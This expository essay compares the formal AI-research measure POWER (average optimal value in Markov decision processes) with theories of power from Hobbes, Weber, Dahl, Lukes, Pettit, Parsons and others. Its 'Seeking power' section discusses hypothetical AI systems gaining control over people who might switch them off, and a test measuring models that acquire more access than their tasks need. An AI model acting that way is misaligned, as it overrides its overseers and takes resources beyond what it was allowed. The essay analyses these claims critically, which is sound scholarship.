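# Formal POWER as average optimal value, compared with political, economic and social power

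## Two meanings of power, and the model behind the formal one

In research on artificial intelligence, POWER (in capitals) is a mathematical quantity that measures, roughly, how well an agent could do on average over many goals it might have. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to clarify a dispute about whether highly intelligent machines would tend to seek power. Political and social theorists have argued about power for much longer, and many of them use the word for a relation between people in which one party controls, constrains or shapes another. Whether an agent that gains POWER also gains power in this social sense depends on further conditions.

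### Ability and control

A castaway alone on an island has been eating what washes up. Once he learns to fish, he can feed himself and use the hours he saves to build a hut or tend a signal fire. His power has grown in an ordinary sense of the word, without taking any from others, because nobody else is there.

An official who can have people arrested may be unable to fish or build huts, but other people adjust their behavior because she could take away their liberty. Theorists would say the castaway has power-to, which is an agent's ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not they affect anyone else. The official has power-over, a relation in which one party can control, constrain or shape what another does, can do or wants.

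Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of power-to. In *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness*, the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". Some of these means are faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Others, which he called instrumental, are things such as riches, reputation and friends, which a person gains through those faculties or through luck and then uses to gain more. Hobbes thought that power grows like the speed of a heavy body, which moves faster the further it travels. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist writing in 1972, reached a similar view from the word's root. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) recounts, she pointed to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able", and concluded that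 power is whatever makes somebody capable of doing something. Vinten (2025), in *Power*, gives the Latin verb in its classical form, *posse*, and reaches the same conclusion.

The usual starting point for power-over is the sociologist Max Weber (1922), who defined power (*Macht*) in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that one actor within a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. The castaway has no power in this sense, because he is in no social relationship. Weber found this notion very broad, since almost any personal quality or circumstance might enable someone to impose his will, so he also defined a narrower one, imperative control (*Herrschaft*), as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. The official has imperative control over her officers,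 who obey her, and power over the man they take away, since she gets her way despite his resistance even if he obeys nobody. Most of the later debate in political science, from Robert Dahl to Steven Lukes, is also about power-over.

Both kinds of power can exist without being used. Vinten borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's example of a traffic warden, whose power to issue fines keeps motorists from parking on double yellow lines even when she is not writing tickets.

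Philosophers disagree about whether to classify power-over as a kind of power-to, namely the ability to get one's way with other people. Hobbes's definition covers the official, because her officers are her present means, as a net is the castaway's. Amy Allen accepts this classification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and so does Lukes in his later work, while Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two expressions name different concepts. The blog post *social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes Pitkin's argument that a man may have power over others, which is relational, but may also have power to accomplish something by himself, which "is not relational at all". *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) describes an ongoing rivalry between a conception that reduces all social power to power-over and another that treats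 the power to effect outcomes as the core notion and power-over as one form of it.

*Power to and power over* (2012) argues from the opposite direction that power-to also refers to social relations, so power-to and power-over are aspects of a single concept of social power. This is hard to deny among people who live together. A citizen's power to build a house depends on neighbours, lenders and courts, and a change in what they may do to her changes what she can do. The objection applies much less to the castaway, whose ability is not social power in the first place. His case matters here because the mathematical definition starts from an agent in very nearly his position.

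### A world with three states

That definition uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choice over time. An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action will lead from one state to another.

The castaway's world has three states: on the beach, at the reef, and adrift on a raft. From the beach, he can stay put, wade out to the reef or push off on the raft. From the reef, he can stay or wade back. Once adrift, he stays adrift whatever he does, so that state is terminal. Each action takes one time step and, for now, always works.

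A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. With three actions on the beach, two at the reef and in effect one on the raft, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 policies. Starting from the beach, they produce only four different paths, because the action chosen for the reef matters only if the man goes there.

The reward function assigns a number to each state and so represents a goal the agent might have. Suppose he wants fish. The reef gets 4, the beach gets 1 because it has a few crabs, and the raft gets 0. The last part of the model is the discount rate, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. Despite the name, a higher γ means a more patient agent.

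The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it brings from a given starting state, with the reward for that starting state included. From the beach, with γ at 0.5, the four lives come out as follows:

- Stay on the beach for ever: 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.
- Push off on the raft: 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1.
- Wade to the reef and stay there: 1 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 5.
- Go back and forth between beach and reef: 1 + 2 + 0.25 + 0.5 + … = 4.

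The optimal value of a state is the highest of these figures, which here is 5. If he starts at the reef, the best he can do is stay, which gives 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8. If he starts adrift, his optimal value is 0.

The model can also include chance. Suppose the surf is rough, so an attempt to reach the reef succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves him on the beach. Let V be the value of the beach under the policy of always trying. He collects 1 now, and one step later he is either at the reef, worth 8, or back on the beach, worth V. So V = 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 8 + ½ × V), which gives V = 4. Trying is still his best policy, but the surf lowers the beach's optimal value by 1.

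His patience can change what he should do. Suppose the surf is calm again, the reef is worth 2, the beach is worth 0, and the raft is worth 3 because it drifts through a shipping lane. He is at the reef and must spend a step on the beach before he can reach the raft. At γ = 0.5, staying is worth 4 and leaving 3.5, so he stays. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 20 and leaving 26.3, so he leaves. Leaving is better whenever γ is above two thirds.

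All of this holds the goal fixed. Now vary it, with γ back at 0.5. Besides the man who wants fish, imagine one who wants rescue (beach 1, reef 0, raft 4) and one who wants shelter (beach 4, reef 1, raft 0). Their optimal values are:

| Goal | Starting on the beach | Starting at the reef | Starting adrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Rescue | 5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Shelter | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Being adrift is the best position for the man who wants rescue but worthless to the other two, while the beach is worth at least 5 to all three. Someone who had to choose a starting place before learning which man he would be would have good reason to choose the beach, since every state can be reached from it. POWER makes this intuition exact by averaging optimal value over possible goals, after removing the reward for the present state.

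Optimal value measures a capacity, namely what the agent would get from its best policy, whether or not it ever follows that policy. Similarly, the traffic warden has power even when not writing tickets. Turner and colleagues adopt what they call the dispositional view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the terms used above, this is power-to.

The model also has only one agent. Other people can appear only in the description of the states and in the probabilities of moving between them. An MDP for the official could include a state in which her loudest critic is in jail and an action that puts him there. That action might raise her optimal value under many goals, but a faster car might raise it by exactly as much, and the resulting figure would not show which of the two had caused the increase.

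### "Seeking power"

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same means, such as resources or survival, because these help with a wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012, and its best-known application is the prediction that capable AI systems would seek power.

The meaning of the prediction depends on which kind of power it refers to. Turner and colleagues illustrate their formal sense of power with everyday examples. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals are out of reach. They define an action as power-seeking if it leads to states where the agent has more power. By that definition, a castaway with no special wish for rescue seeks power when he declines to get on the raft. But the same paper opens with the worry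 that power-seeking agents "might gain power over humans", which is the kind of power an official has.

Writing on AI risk often shifts from one sense to the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains power-seeking as a preference for keeping options open, for instance while running a company's supply chain efficiently, rather than a desire to dominate humans. It then describes a more capable system, which might rationally conclude that it should gain control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the people who might turn it off. That conclusion may be correct for some systems, but the supply-chain case does not establish its premises that people stand in the system's way and that controlling them would serve it better than alternatives such as persuading them or leaving them alone. The same shift is visible in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, where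 Tarsney (2025) summarises the standard argument as an inference from the usefulness of power for many goals to the pursuit of power over humanity. He concludes that the claim of convergence contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

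In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will do. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He adds that seeking power, as formally defined, is compatible with many goals, including a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

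Tests of current AI models use "power" in another sense. *SysAdmin* (2026) gives a model the role of an autonomous system administrator that is supposed to have only the access its work requires, and measures power-seeking as the gap between the resources the model acquires and those it needed to succeed. A wide gap would be a good reason not to trust the model with a real network, but would not by itself show that anyone had lost control.

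In the theorem that "optimal policies tend to seek power", power means ability, not subjugation. The result is not necessarily harmless, though, because ability sometimes turns into control over others without the ability itself changing. Suppose a second castaway, who cannot fish, washes up on the island. The first man is no better at fishing than he was the day before, but he can now ask for labour or obedience in return for a meal, and the newcomer may have no better offer.

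So the first question is whether more ability implies more control over others and, if it does only sometimes, what must be true of the others' position when it does. The second is what happens if total ability can grow. If the reef holds a fixed number of fish and the two men want nothing else, the situation is constant-sum, so one man gains exactly what the other loses. If the first man teaches the second to fish, and together they build a boat that neither could have built alone, the situation is positive-sum, and a rise in one man's power-to is not evidence that the other's has fallen.

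## Power as control over others, from Dahl to Pettit, 1957–1997

Whether the castaway who can fish is able to make the newcomer work for him depends largely on how hungry the newcomer is, whether he would have gathered firewood anyway, and whether he has another way to get a meal. Between 1957 and 1997, theorists of power-over disagreed about which facts about the weaker party count, but all of them needed some, and a single-agent measure does not represent these facts separately. In this literature, A is commonly the party that has power and B is the party over whom A has it.

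### Changing what someone does

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl compared two men giving orders to traffic. One stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. The other is a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight on, and when he orders them to turn, they turn. Only the policeman changes what the drivers do, so Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do ...". He limited the definition to relations among people, though A and B may also be groups, offices or governments.

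On this view, the statement that the President has power over Congress conveys very little. A fuller statement of A's power over B gives its base, means, scope and amount. The base consists of the resources A can draw on, which for a president include patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. These resources are inert until A uses them, and the means are the ways of using them, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the set of responses A can get from B, such as passing a bill or letting a veto stand. The amount is how much A's action changes the chance of such a response.

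Dahl gave the amount a formula. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A takes a certain action, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not take it. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂,

where M stands for *Macht*, Weber's word.

Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and the request gives Dahl no power over Jones's reading. If Dahl instead threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base is the right to fail students, the means is the threat, and the scope is Jones's holiday reading.

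M reaches its maximum of 1 when B is certain to do x if A acts and certain not to do it otherwise. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the son goes swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in, the father has what Dahl called negative power. The formula does not include A's intentions, so a researcher has to decide which responses count as the positive direction.

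M depends, through p₂, on what B would do without A's action. Suppose Jones had already planned to read the book, so that p₂ was 0.99. Dahl would have the same right to fail him and could make the same threat, but M would be zero. A has power in Dahl's sense only if B is disposed to do one thing when left alone and another when A acts.

Dahl added two conditions that help trace who controls whom. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. For example, a company president whose staff always carry out his new policies can seem to be in charge even when the head of sales suggested every one of those policies to him beforehand.

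Comparing the power of different people is harder. Dahl could get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students parking near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought one could not say who had more power, because no valid formula combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into a single scale. Researchers can rank people by one of these only when the other two are the same, and they have to judge what counts as the same. Getting 49 undergraduates to support a bill, for example, is not equivalent to getting 49 senators to do so.

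### Ranking senators by their votes

Dahl tried the measure on the United States Senate, where the kind of response was roughly constant. With his colleagues March and Nasatir, he ranked the 34 senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Ideally, they would have compared how often the Senate passed a bill when a senator worked for it, when he worked against it, and when he did nothing. But nobody keeps a systematic record of what senators do before a vote, so they took each senator's recorded vote as a sign of what he had done beforehand.

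They then compared senators in pairs. Ordinarily, Senator George ranked above Senator Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George favoured and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland favoured and George opposed. The 34 senators make 561 possible pairs, of which the study tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy. George ranked first on taxes and high on foreign policy. Millikin ranked second on taxes but in the lowest group on foreign policy, which supports Dahl's view that a statement about someone's power must specify its scope.

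Dahl pointed out how the rankings could go wrong. A senator might never try to persuade anyone, but guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If he always guesses correctly, the probability that a bill passes is 1 when he votes for it and 0 when he votes against it. He therefore gets the highest possible score, although the outcomes would have been the same without his vote. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A satellite is a chameleon who copies one powerful colleague. If Senator Hoey had followed George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), he would have ranked as high as George while influencing nobody.

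The ranking can also mislead when a senator copies no one. A senator whose opinions lie near the middle of the chamber will tend to be on the winning side, even if he never changes a colleague's mind. Macrae and Price (1959), in *Scale positions and "power" in the senate*, reviewed Dahl's concept of power, emphasizing its difficulties.

These problems don't invalidate the definition, since a chameleon's true M is zero. But the roll calls don't provide p₂, the chance that the others would have voted as they did if he had done nothing. Dahl ended with an imaginary dialogue in which a critic argues that researchers should give up the general concept because they can almost never make the observations it requires. The reply is that an ideal measure still helps them see how their practical measures are defective. The same missing probability was also a problem in the studies of city politics that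 followed.

### Winners and losers in New Haven

In the 1950s, several sociologists concluded that small elites ran American communities. Floyd Hunter based *Community Power Structure* (1953) partly on asking leaders in a large southern city to choose ten people from a list of forty to take charge of a project. From their answers, he inferred a pyramid in which a few top leaders made the key decisions. Dahl objected that the question did not separate taxes, schools and efforts to attract industry, so it could not show whether the same people were powerful on all three. In a further paper in 1958, he proposed a test for whether an elite ruled. Researchers would have to identify its members, take a fair sample of key decisions in which they wanted something different from other groups, and find that they regularly got their way.

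Dahl applied this approach to New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961), which studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. According to Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Dahl recorded for each decision who had initiated the proposal that was finally adopted, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He counted these as successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential.

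Different people prevailed in different areas. Dahl concluded that no single elite governed New Haven and that power there was dispersed among several groups, a view called pluralism. He also argued that voters had indirect influence, because elected politicians anticipated the next election when making decisions. None of the fifty prominent citizens interviewed for the study hinted at a group of notables working behind the scenes.

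The count of successes was a narrower test than Dahl's 1957 definition. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited* (2021), points out that it was only one of six practical measures of influence in Dahl's book, although critics treated it as his whole concept of power. Under this measure, A counts as powerful only if B openly wants something else and loses. It leaves out anyone who never makes a proposal, whether because they are content or because they expect to fail.

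### Keeping issues off the agenda

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that such a count records only one face of power. A can also prevail by upholding values and procedures that keep B's complaint from becoming a public issue. They borrowed the phrase "the mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who used it to describe organization because any way of organizing politics makes some conflicts easy to raise and others hard.

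*Two Faces of Power* takes some of its evidence from New Haven, where a body of leading citizens, the Citizens Action Commission, reviewed the redevelopment plans of the mayor, Richard Lee. The commission neither vetoed his proposals nor put forward its own, which suggested to Dahl that it had almost no power. But Dahl also reported that Lee was very good at estimating what the commission would accept. As the paper observes, the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it might oppose, so counting vetoes cannot show whether it was weak or powerful. Interviews would not settle the matter either, since a group whose position nobody has seriously challenged may not realise that it dominates.

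In their next paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) were more explicit about what power requires of the person subject to it. They rejected the idea, which they traced to Hobbes, that power is something a person owns. One cannot have power in a vacuum, they wrote, "but only in relation to someone else". Their account is relational, like Weber's.

Bachrach and Baratz illustrated the difference between power, authority and force with a sentry who levels his gun at three men in turn and orders each to halt or be shot. The first is a soldier who stops because he believes in obeying sentries. He would have stopped even for an unarmed sentry, so the sentry has authority over him but not power. The second is a saboteur who rushes the gate and is shot dead. The sentry has used force against him but not power, because he did not comply. The third man wants to die but cannot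 bring himself to take his own life, so he ignores the order and the sentry shoots him. Bachrach and Baratz say this man exercises power over the sentry, because the sentry would face dishonour and prison if he did not fire.

The sentry has the same gun and gives the same order each time, but he never has power in their sense. He would have it over a fourth man who wanted to get in but stopped because he was afraid of the gun. A has this kind of power over B only if B wants something that conflicts with what A wants and complies for fear of a penalty. B must also understand A's demand, regard the threatened penalty as a loss, mind it more than losing what he would give up by complying, and believe that A would carry out the threat. The sentry would therefore have no power over a deaf man who could not hear the order, and a President would gain none by threatening hostility to a congressman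 who expected it to win him votes.

Bachrach and Baratz used "power" more narrowly than Dahl. He let power, influence and control stand for one basic idea, whereas they separated power from influence, authority and force, and held that each of these can keep an issue from arising. They called the result nondecision-making. Their example was the school administrators of a small town that two sociologists had studied under the name Springdale. The administrators had serious grievances, but they kept quiet, so no official had to turn them down. They knew that the townspeople held rural values, preferred leaders who were not professionals, and expected decisions to be unanimous.

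Behaviourists, who wanted political science to rest on observable conduct, replied that nobody can observe a non-event. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, argued that for every event there are infinitely many non-events, so a researcher needs some way to choose which to study. If people in the town had pursued an outcome and failed to get it, he thought the New Haven method had a reasonable chance of capturing that. If nobody had pursued it, an outsider was deciding which non-events mattered, and that choice was likely to prejudice the result. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people left to themselves would protest, and they do not, then either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

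Bachrach and Baratz had a fair answer to the first of these objections. A nondecision is invisible, but a researcher can observe the grievance and the rules or values that discourage people from voicing it. In Springdale, the administrators could say what they resented and why they had not complained. This answer works only where B has a grievance and knows it. Bachrach and Baratz accepted this limit in a 1970 book. They wrote that where there is no conflict, open or hidden, one has to presume that people agree with the existing order, and that whether the agreement is genuine is perhaps a question for a philosopher.

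### Shaping what people want

Suppose the fisherman on the island tells the newcomer that reef fish are poisonous unless an expert catches them. The newcomer believes him, so he never asks to learn how to fish and is grateful for every meal he works for. The two never argue about it, and the newcomer has no grievance to suppress.

Lukes thought that the two earlier views would miss power in cases like this one. He called them one-dimensional and two-dimensional, and added a third dimension, in which A shapes B's beliefs and desires so that B accepts his place. Lukes suggested that securing someone's compliance by controlling what he thinks and wants may be the supreme exercise of power. Schools, the mass media and control over information may all do this, without anything as elaborate as brainwashing. It doesn't require a plan either, because institutions can exclude an issue without any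 individual deciding to.

Lukes argued that the three views interpret the same underlying concept, on which A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to ...". They differ in what they count as interests. For the pluralists, B's interests are the policies he openly supports. Bachrach and Baratz add grievances that B has but cannot get a hearing for. Lukes adds what B would want if the system that works against him had not also shaped his wants. On this third view, B can be content and still be subject to power, provided that he has interests he does not recognise and A's influence helps explain why he does not recognise them.

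Dahl had considered this possibility in 1958, when he wrote that an elite might influence ideas so strongly as to produce "a kind of false consensus", as *Two Faces of Power* notes, but he thought only a study of concrete decisions could confirm it. Baldwin quotes a reviewer who found *Who Governs?* full of insights about political myths and belief systems, and he argues that the 1957 definition covers all three dimensions. His case is good, because if x can be a thought or a wish as well as an action, p₁ − p₂ applies to the newcomer's beliefs as easily as to Jones's reading. Lukes later agreed that the definition was broad enough, but replied that it was too broad to be the concept that had guided the New Haven research.

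The definition does not include a method for finding p₂. Lukes argued that any claim that A has exercised power implies a claim about what B would otherwise have done or thought. When A and B openly disagree, the researcher can infer this from the disagreement, since B presumably would have done what he was asking for. Without open conflict, the researcher needs other evidence that B would have thought or acted differently, and also has to identify the mechanism by which A prevented it.

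Comparing cases with and without A's action may fail when several parties push in the same direction. Suppose two lecturers each threaten to fail Jones unless he reads the book over the holiday, and either threat would be enough. The first lecturer's threat doesn't change the probability that he reads it, because the second lecturer threatens him anyway. The same is true in reverse, so M is zero for each lecturer, although together their threats make him read the book. Lukes said that each exercises power in an "operative" sense, because each does enough to produce the result, but not in the "effective" sense of making a difference to it.

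Lukes used *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) as an example of how to study things that do not happen. In it, Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had been slow to take up the issue of dirty air. He first showed that neither pollution levels nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the differences. He then compared two neighbouring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962.

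As Lukes reports it, Crenson's explanation was that one company, US Steel, dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organization, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel had founded Gary, and the city's prosperity depended on it. Crenson argued that for years the company did not have to campaign against pollution controls, because its reputation was enough to make local politicians anticipate its reaction and leave the subject alone.

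The comparison makes it more plausible that Gary would have acted sooner if its politicians had depended less on one employer. A neighboring city with similar people and similar air did act sooner, which gives Polsby a reason for picking out this missing event rather than another. But two cities are too few to show how much of the delay was due to the company and how much to the party organization. The comparison is also better evidence of agenda control than of shaped wants, because a resident who hated the smoke but thought it hopeless to complain would have been as quiet as one who had come to regard the smoke as normal. Lukes placed Crenson's book on the borderline between the second view and the third.

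### What are someone's real interests?

People in Gary may have had another reason to keep quiet. Lukes thought it reasonable to expect that people would rather not be poisoned, assuming that pollution control did not mean unemployment. Baldwin objects that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". If a steelworker believes he will lose his job if the air is cleaned up, his silence may reflect a choice between two things he wants. An economist would call the value of the job he gives up the opportunity cost of clean air. If US Steel is the reason he faces that choice, he may still be subject to power, but it would be power over his options, and he might understand his own interests perfectly well.

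The pluralists also objected more generally to the idea of real interests. Polsby wrote that an analyst who claims to know the true interests of a class can always accuse its members of false consciousness when they disagree with him. No behaviour could then count against his theory, because he could take workers' protest as a sign that they had recognised their interests and a lack of protest as a sign that someone had misled them.

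Lukes answered that B's real interests are what B would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, and in particular independently of A's power, so neither A nor the analyst decides what they are. The analyst should therefore look at what B chooses when A's influence weakens, or at what similar people choose when A's influence does not reach them. In the newcomer's case, a third castaway might wash up with a book about fish. If the newcomer reads it and at once asks for fishing lessons, that is good evidence that the false warning had worked against his interests, but if he still prefers gathering firewood, that is evidence that it had not.

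This makes some claims about real interests testable, including some false ones. It works less well when A's influence has lasted a lifetime or reaches everybody. People who leave a closed community come under new influences, so somebody still has to judge which of their choices are autonomous. Lukes required only "relative" autonomy and did not claim to have removed such judgments. He held that power is an essentially contested concept because any way of identifying it depends on moral and political values about which people will keep disagreeing.

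Lukes also considered whether A can have power over B in B's real interests, as when a doctor insists on a treatment the patient refuses but would later be glad of. One answer is that A has power at first but loses it once B recognises his real interests. Lukes saw that a tyrant could use this as an excuse. Another answer is that B has a real interest in his own autonomy, so almost any control over him against his will is contrary to his interests. That would protect B from the tyrant, but it would also make most influence count as power. Lukes was attracted to the second answer but adopted the first, and to guard against its abuse he required evidence of what B would choose. In the second edition of his book (2005), he withdrew the definition that had made harm to B's interests part of the meaning of power.

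### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is not free even if a kindly master lets him work, marry and travel as he pleases. The master may never have punished him or deceived him about his situation, and may not intend to, but he could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

For Pettit, A dominates B to the extent that A has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that B could otherwise make. Interference means making B's choices worse on purpose, for instance by force, threats or manipulation. It is arbitrary when A can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Because the capacity is enough for domination, a master who never uses it still dominates his slave, though the slave is much better off than one with a cruel master.

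Counting decisions, as in the New Haven study, would not reveal the master's power, because the slave never loses a dispute. The slave may have no suppressed complaint, and his wants may be his own. His master does not affect him in a way contrary to his interests, unless autonomy itself counts as an interest, as Lukes was tempted to say. Dahl's formula does capture the master's power, because an order to stay at home this evening might raise the chance of the slave's staying from 0.01 to 0.99. That gives an M of 0.98, whether or not the master ever gives the order.

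But M would be just as high for a judge who orders a witness to stay in town. The witness can have a lawyer challenge the order, and a higher court can overturn it if the judge had no good grounds. Pettit would say that the judge interferes with the witness without dominating her, as long as these checks force him to respect her interests. The master dominates the slave without interfering. To tell the two cases apart, one needs to know what B could do if A abused his position, as well as how B would respond to A.

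Those who think of freedom as the absence of interference can reply that if the master is certain never to interfere, the slave can do everything a free man in the same circumstances can do, and it is hard to say what he has lost. If there is some chance that the master will interfere, they can say that this chance makes the slave less free, without needing a separate idea of domination. Pettit answers that the slave has his choices only as long as his master remains well disposed. The slave therefore has reason to flatter the master, watch his moods and avoid whatever might annoy him, and these precautions may be what keeps the chance of interference low.

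Kindness, however long it lasts, therefore cannot end domination. Pettit considered two remedies: giving the weaker party enough resources to defend himself or retaliate, and placing both parties under laws that prevent or penalise arbitrary interference. If a court will hear the slave's case and free him, the master no longer dominates him, even if the master's wealth, temper and treatment of him have not changed.

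## Power as ability, and whether one side's gain is another's loss, 1938–2005

When a court frees a slave, his master loses the right to command him. If the freed man then learns carpentry, he gains an ability and nobody loses anything. Theories about A's control over B hardly cover this second gain. But from the 1930s on, other writers treated power as a capacity, and some argued that a whole society could come to have more of it.

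### Intended effects

In *Power: A New Social Analysis*, Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". His book is mostly about power over people, but the definition doesn't require a second person. The castaway has power in this sense whenever he sets out to catch a fish and catches one.

Russell concluded that power is a quantity, though only a rough one. If two people have similar desires and one achieves everything the other does and more, she has more power. But if two artists both want to paint good pictures and to be rich, and one manages only the pictures and the other only the money, Russell saw no way to say which has more power. His test gives an exact ranking only when one person's achievements include all of the other's. To rank the artists, someone would have to decide how much a good picture counts against a fortune. Dahl's example of his students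 and the New Haven police raised a similar problem. POWER avoids it by averaging over a stated distribution of goals, so its rankings depend on which distribution one chooses.

Russell also compared power to energy. Power takes forms such as wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and any of these can turn into another, as when a rich man buys a newspaper. He thought social scientists should look for the laws of these changes, and that treating one form in isolation, especially the economic one, had caused serious practical errors. His definition doesn't imply that the total amount of power is constant, as the total amount of energy is, since two people can both achieve more of what they intend.

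### A fixed amount to share out

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that real power in the United States was becoming concentrated in a small, privileged and irresponsible class. The sociologist Talcott Parsons disputed this the following year, objecting partly to Mills's facts and partly to what he took Mills to mean by power. He wrote that Mills saw power only as a means by which its holders get what they want by preventing others from getting what they want. Parsons called this the "zero-sum" concept, after games in which gains and losses always add up to zero. In *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, Read (2011) credits Parsons with introducing that term to the study of power, apparently along with "power-to" and "power-over".

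The idea that one side's gain in power is another's loss is much older than its name. Although Hobbes's definition in *Leviathan* mentions no rival, he wrote in *Elements of Law* that when men's powers oppose each other, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Suppose two rival lords have 150 and 100 soldiers. Measured as an excess, their power is +50 and −50, which adds up to zero. If both double their armies, the figures become +100 and −100, which still add up to zero, although the soldiers could now clear twice as much forest. The sum is always zero because each lord's figure is his own soldiers minus his rival's. A measure of what each lord could do on his own would show both of them gaining.

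Much of the dispute over whether power is constant-sum depends on which of these one measures. The international relations theorist Robert Gilpin accepted that two states can both grow richer, but held that one state's gain in power is always another's loss, because power is relative. Relative power is a sensible measure in a war, where each army's strength matters mainly in comparison with the other's, but an odd measure of two countries' ability to stop an epidemic.

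Even power-over can increase on both sides. As Read reports, Baldwin pointed out in 1979 that A may become better able to get B to do something while B becomes better able to influence A. For example, if two firms start buying essential parts from each other, each can now threaten to cut off the other's supply.

Dahl's definition does not make power constant-sum either. A teacher who gets a pupil to read a book he would otherwise have ignored has power over him, and may well have done him good. Read argues that the assumption of conflict came later, when researchers had to estimate what B would have done without A. They assumed that B would have followed his preferences or interests, so they looked for power only where A had made him act against them.

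### Power as credit

Parsons developed his alternative in *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963). He had already described power as a society's capacity to mobilise its resources for goals the public has committed itself to. In his view, power, like wealth, has to be produced before anyone can divide it up, and he used a detailed comparison with money to explain how it is produced.

Parsons thought that a government's instructions work like banknotes. A banknote is only paper, but people accept it for goods because they expect others to accept it from them. Similarly, most citizens obey a new law because they accept the government's right to make it and expect others to obey it too. Force plays the role of the gold that used to back banknotes. A government can use force against people who refuse to comply, but it could not rely on force for every instruction, just as a bank could not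 pay every customer in gold at once.

Banks can also create money. Suppose a town's residents deposit 1,000 coins, and the bank keeps 200 and lends 800 to a boatbuilder. The depositors can still spend the 1,000 in their accounts and the boatbuilder can spend 800, so the town's purchasing power has grown to 1,800 without any new coins. If the boats earn enough to repay the loan, the town also ends up with more goods. This works as long as the depositors trust the bank and the courts make borrowers repay.

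In the political version, citizens deposit trust by supporting leaders and agreeing to obey them without specifying everything the leaders should do. The leaders can then commit the society to projects that nobody specifically ordered, and citizens accept new binding obligations to carry them out. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, in which the American government greatly expanded its role in the economy during the 1930s. He thought this increased the total amount of power and did not merely move it from one group to another.

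The same thing could happen on the island. Suppose ten people now live there, and a sea wall would take 100 days of work. Each would give ten days if the others did, but nobody wants to start alone. They elect a council and agree that it may call on each of them for ten days' work. The council can now get the wall built, which nobody could do before.

Parsons thought the total amount of power could grow, stay constant or shrink. If a bank makes new loans only as fast as borrowers repay old ones, one borrower can get more credit only if another gets less. He thought politics settles into a similar state when leaders and citizens just carry on with their routines, so constant-sum power is a special case of his theory. A run on a bank destroys credit, and widespread distrust can similarly reduce what a government can do. Parsons's example was McCarthyism, the campaign of accusations against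 supposed communists in the 1950s, which undermined the trust that legitimate government depended on.

### Who commands whom

Anthony Giddens (1968), in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*, replied that Parsons's treatment was at least as one-sided as the view it was meant to replace. He argued that Parsons had largely set aside the main disagreements between theories of social integration and theories of coercion. He also argued that Parsons had overlooked who commands whom, even though power as Parsons defined it is always exercised over someone.

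If the council's sea wall protects all ten huts, each resident may gain far more than his ten days of labour were worth. The head of the council could instead use the 100 days to build a wall around his own garden. The council can command the same amount of labour in both cases, but in the second, nine people work ten days each and gain nothing.

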